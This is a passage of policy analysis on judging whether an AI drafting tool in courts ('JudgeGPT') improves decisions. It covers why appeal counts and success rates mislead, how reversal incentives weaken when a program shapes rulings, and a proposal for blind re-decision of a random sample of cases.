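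Appeals fell in the JudgeGPT trial, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Even a large drop would not have shown whether the judges had made fewer mistakes or had written rulings that were harder to challenge.

Changes in the law can have the same effect. If Parliament requires permission for appeals from magistrates, the Crown Court will probably hear fewer of them even if magistrates decide cases as before. The success rate could also mislead people. Suppose the Crown Court now hears 1,000 appeals and allows 400, or 40 percent. If a filter cuts the hearings to 500 and 300 succeed, the success rate rises to 60 percent, but 100 people who would have won no longer do. An amendment to the bill would have delayed the change until the success rate fell below 10 percent. Magistrates could meet that test without making fewer mistakes if more people with hopeless cases appealed.

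Shavell's argument about incentives is also weaker when a program makes or shapes the decision. A judge who is overruled may take more care next time, but a formula changes only if the people who maintain it learn of the ruling and decide to change it. If judges can blame the tool and its designers never hear about the appeals, reversals may not improve anyone's work. A judge who expects an appeal could even check an AI draft less carefully, if she assumes a higher court will catch what she misses.

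To find out whether its decisions have improved, a court could have experienced judges decide a random sample of cases again from the full file, without seeing the first result. With 200 cases and a true error rate of 5 percent, the estimate would usually fall between about 2 and 8 percent, so the court would need a larger sample to detect a modest change. It would also have to decide what counts as a mistake, because two careful judges may disagree. But the sample would include people who never thought of appealing, whom appeal statistics leave out.
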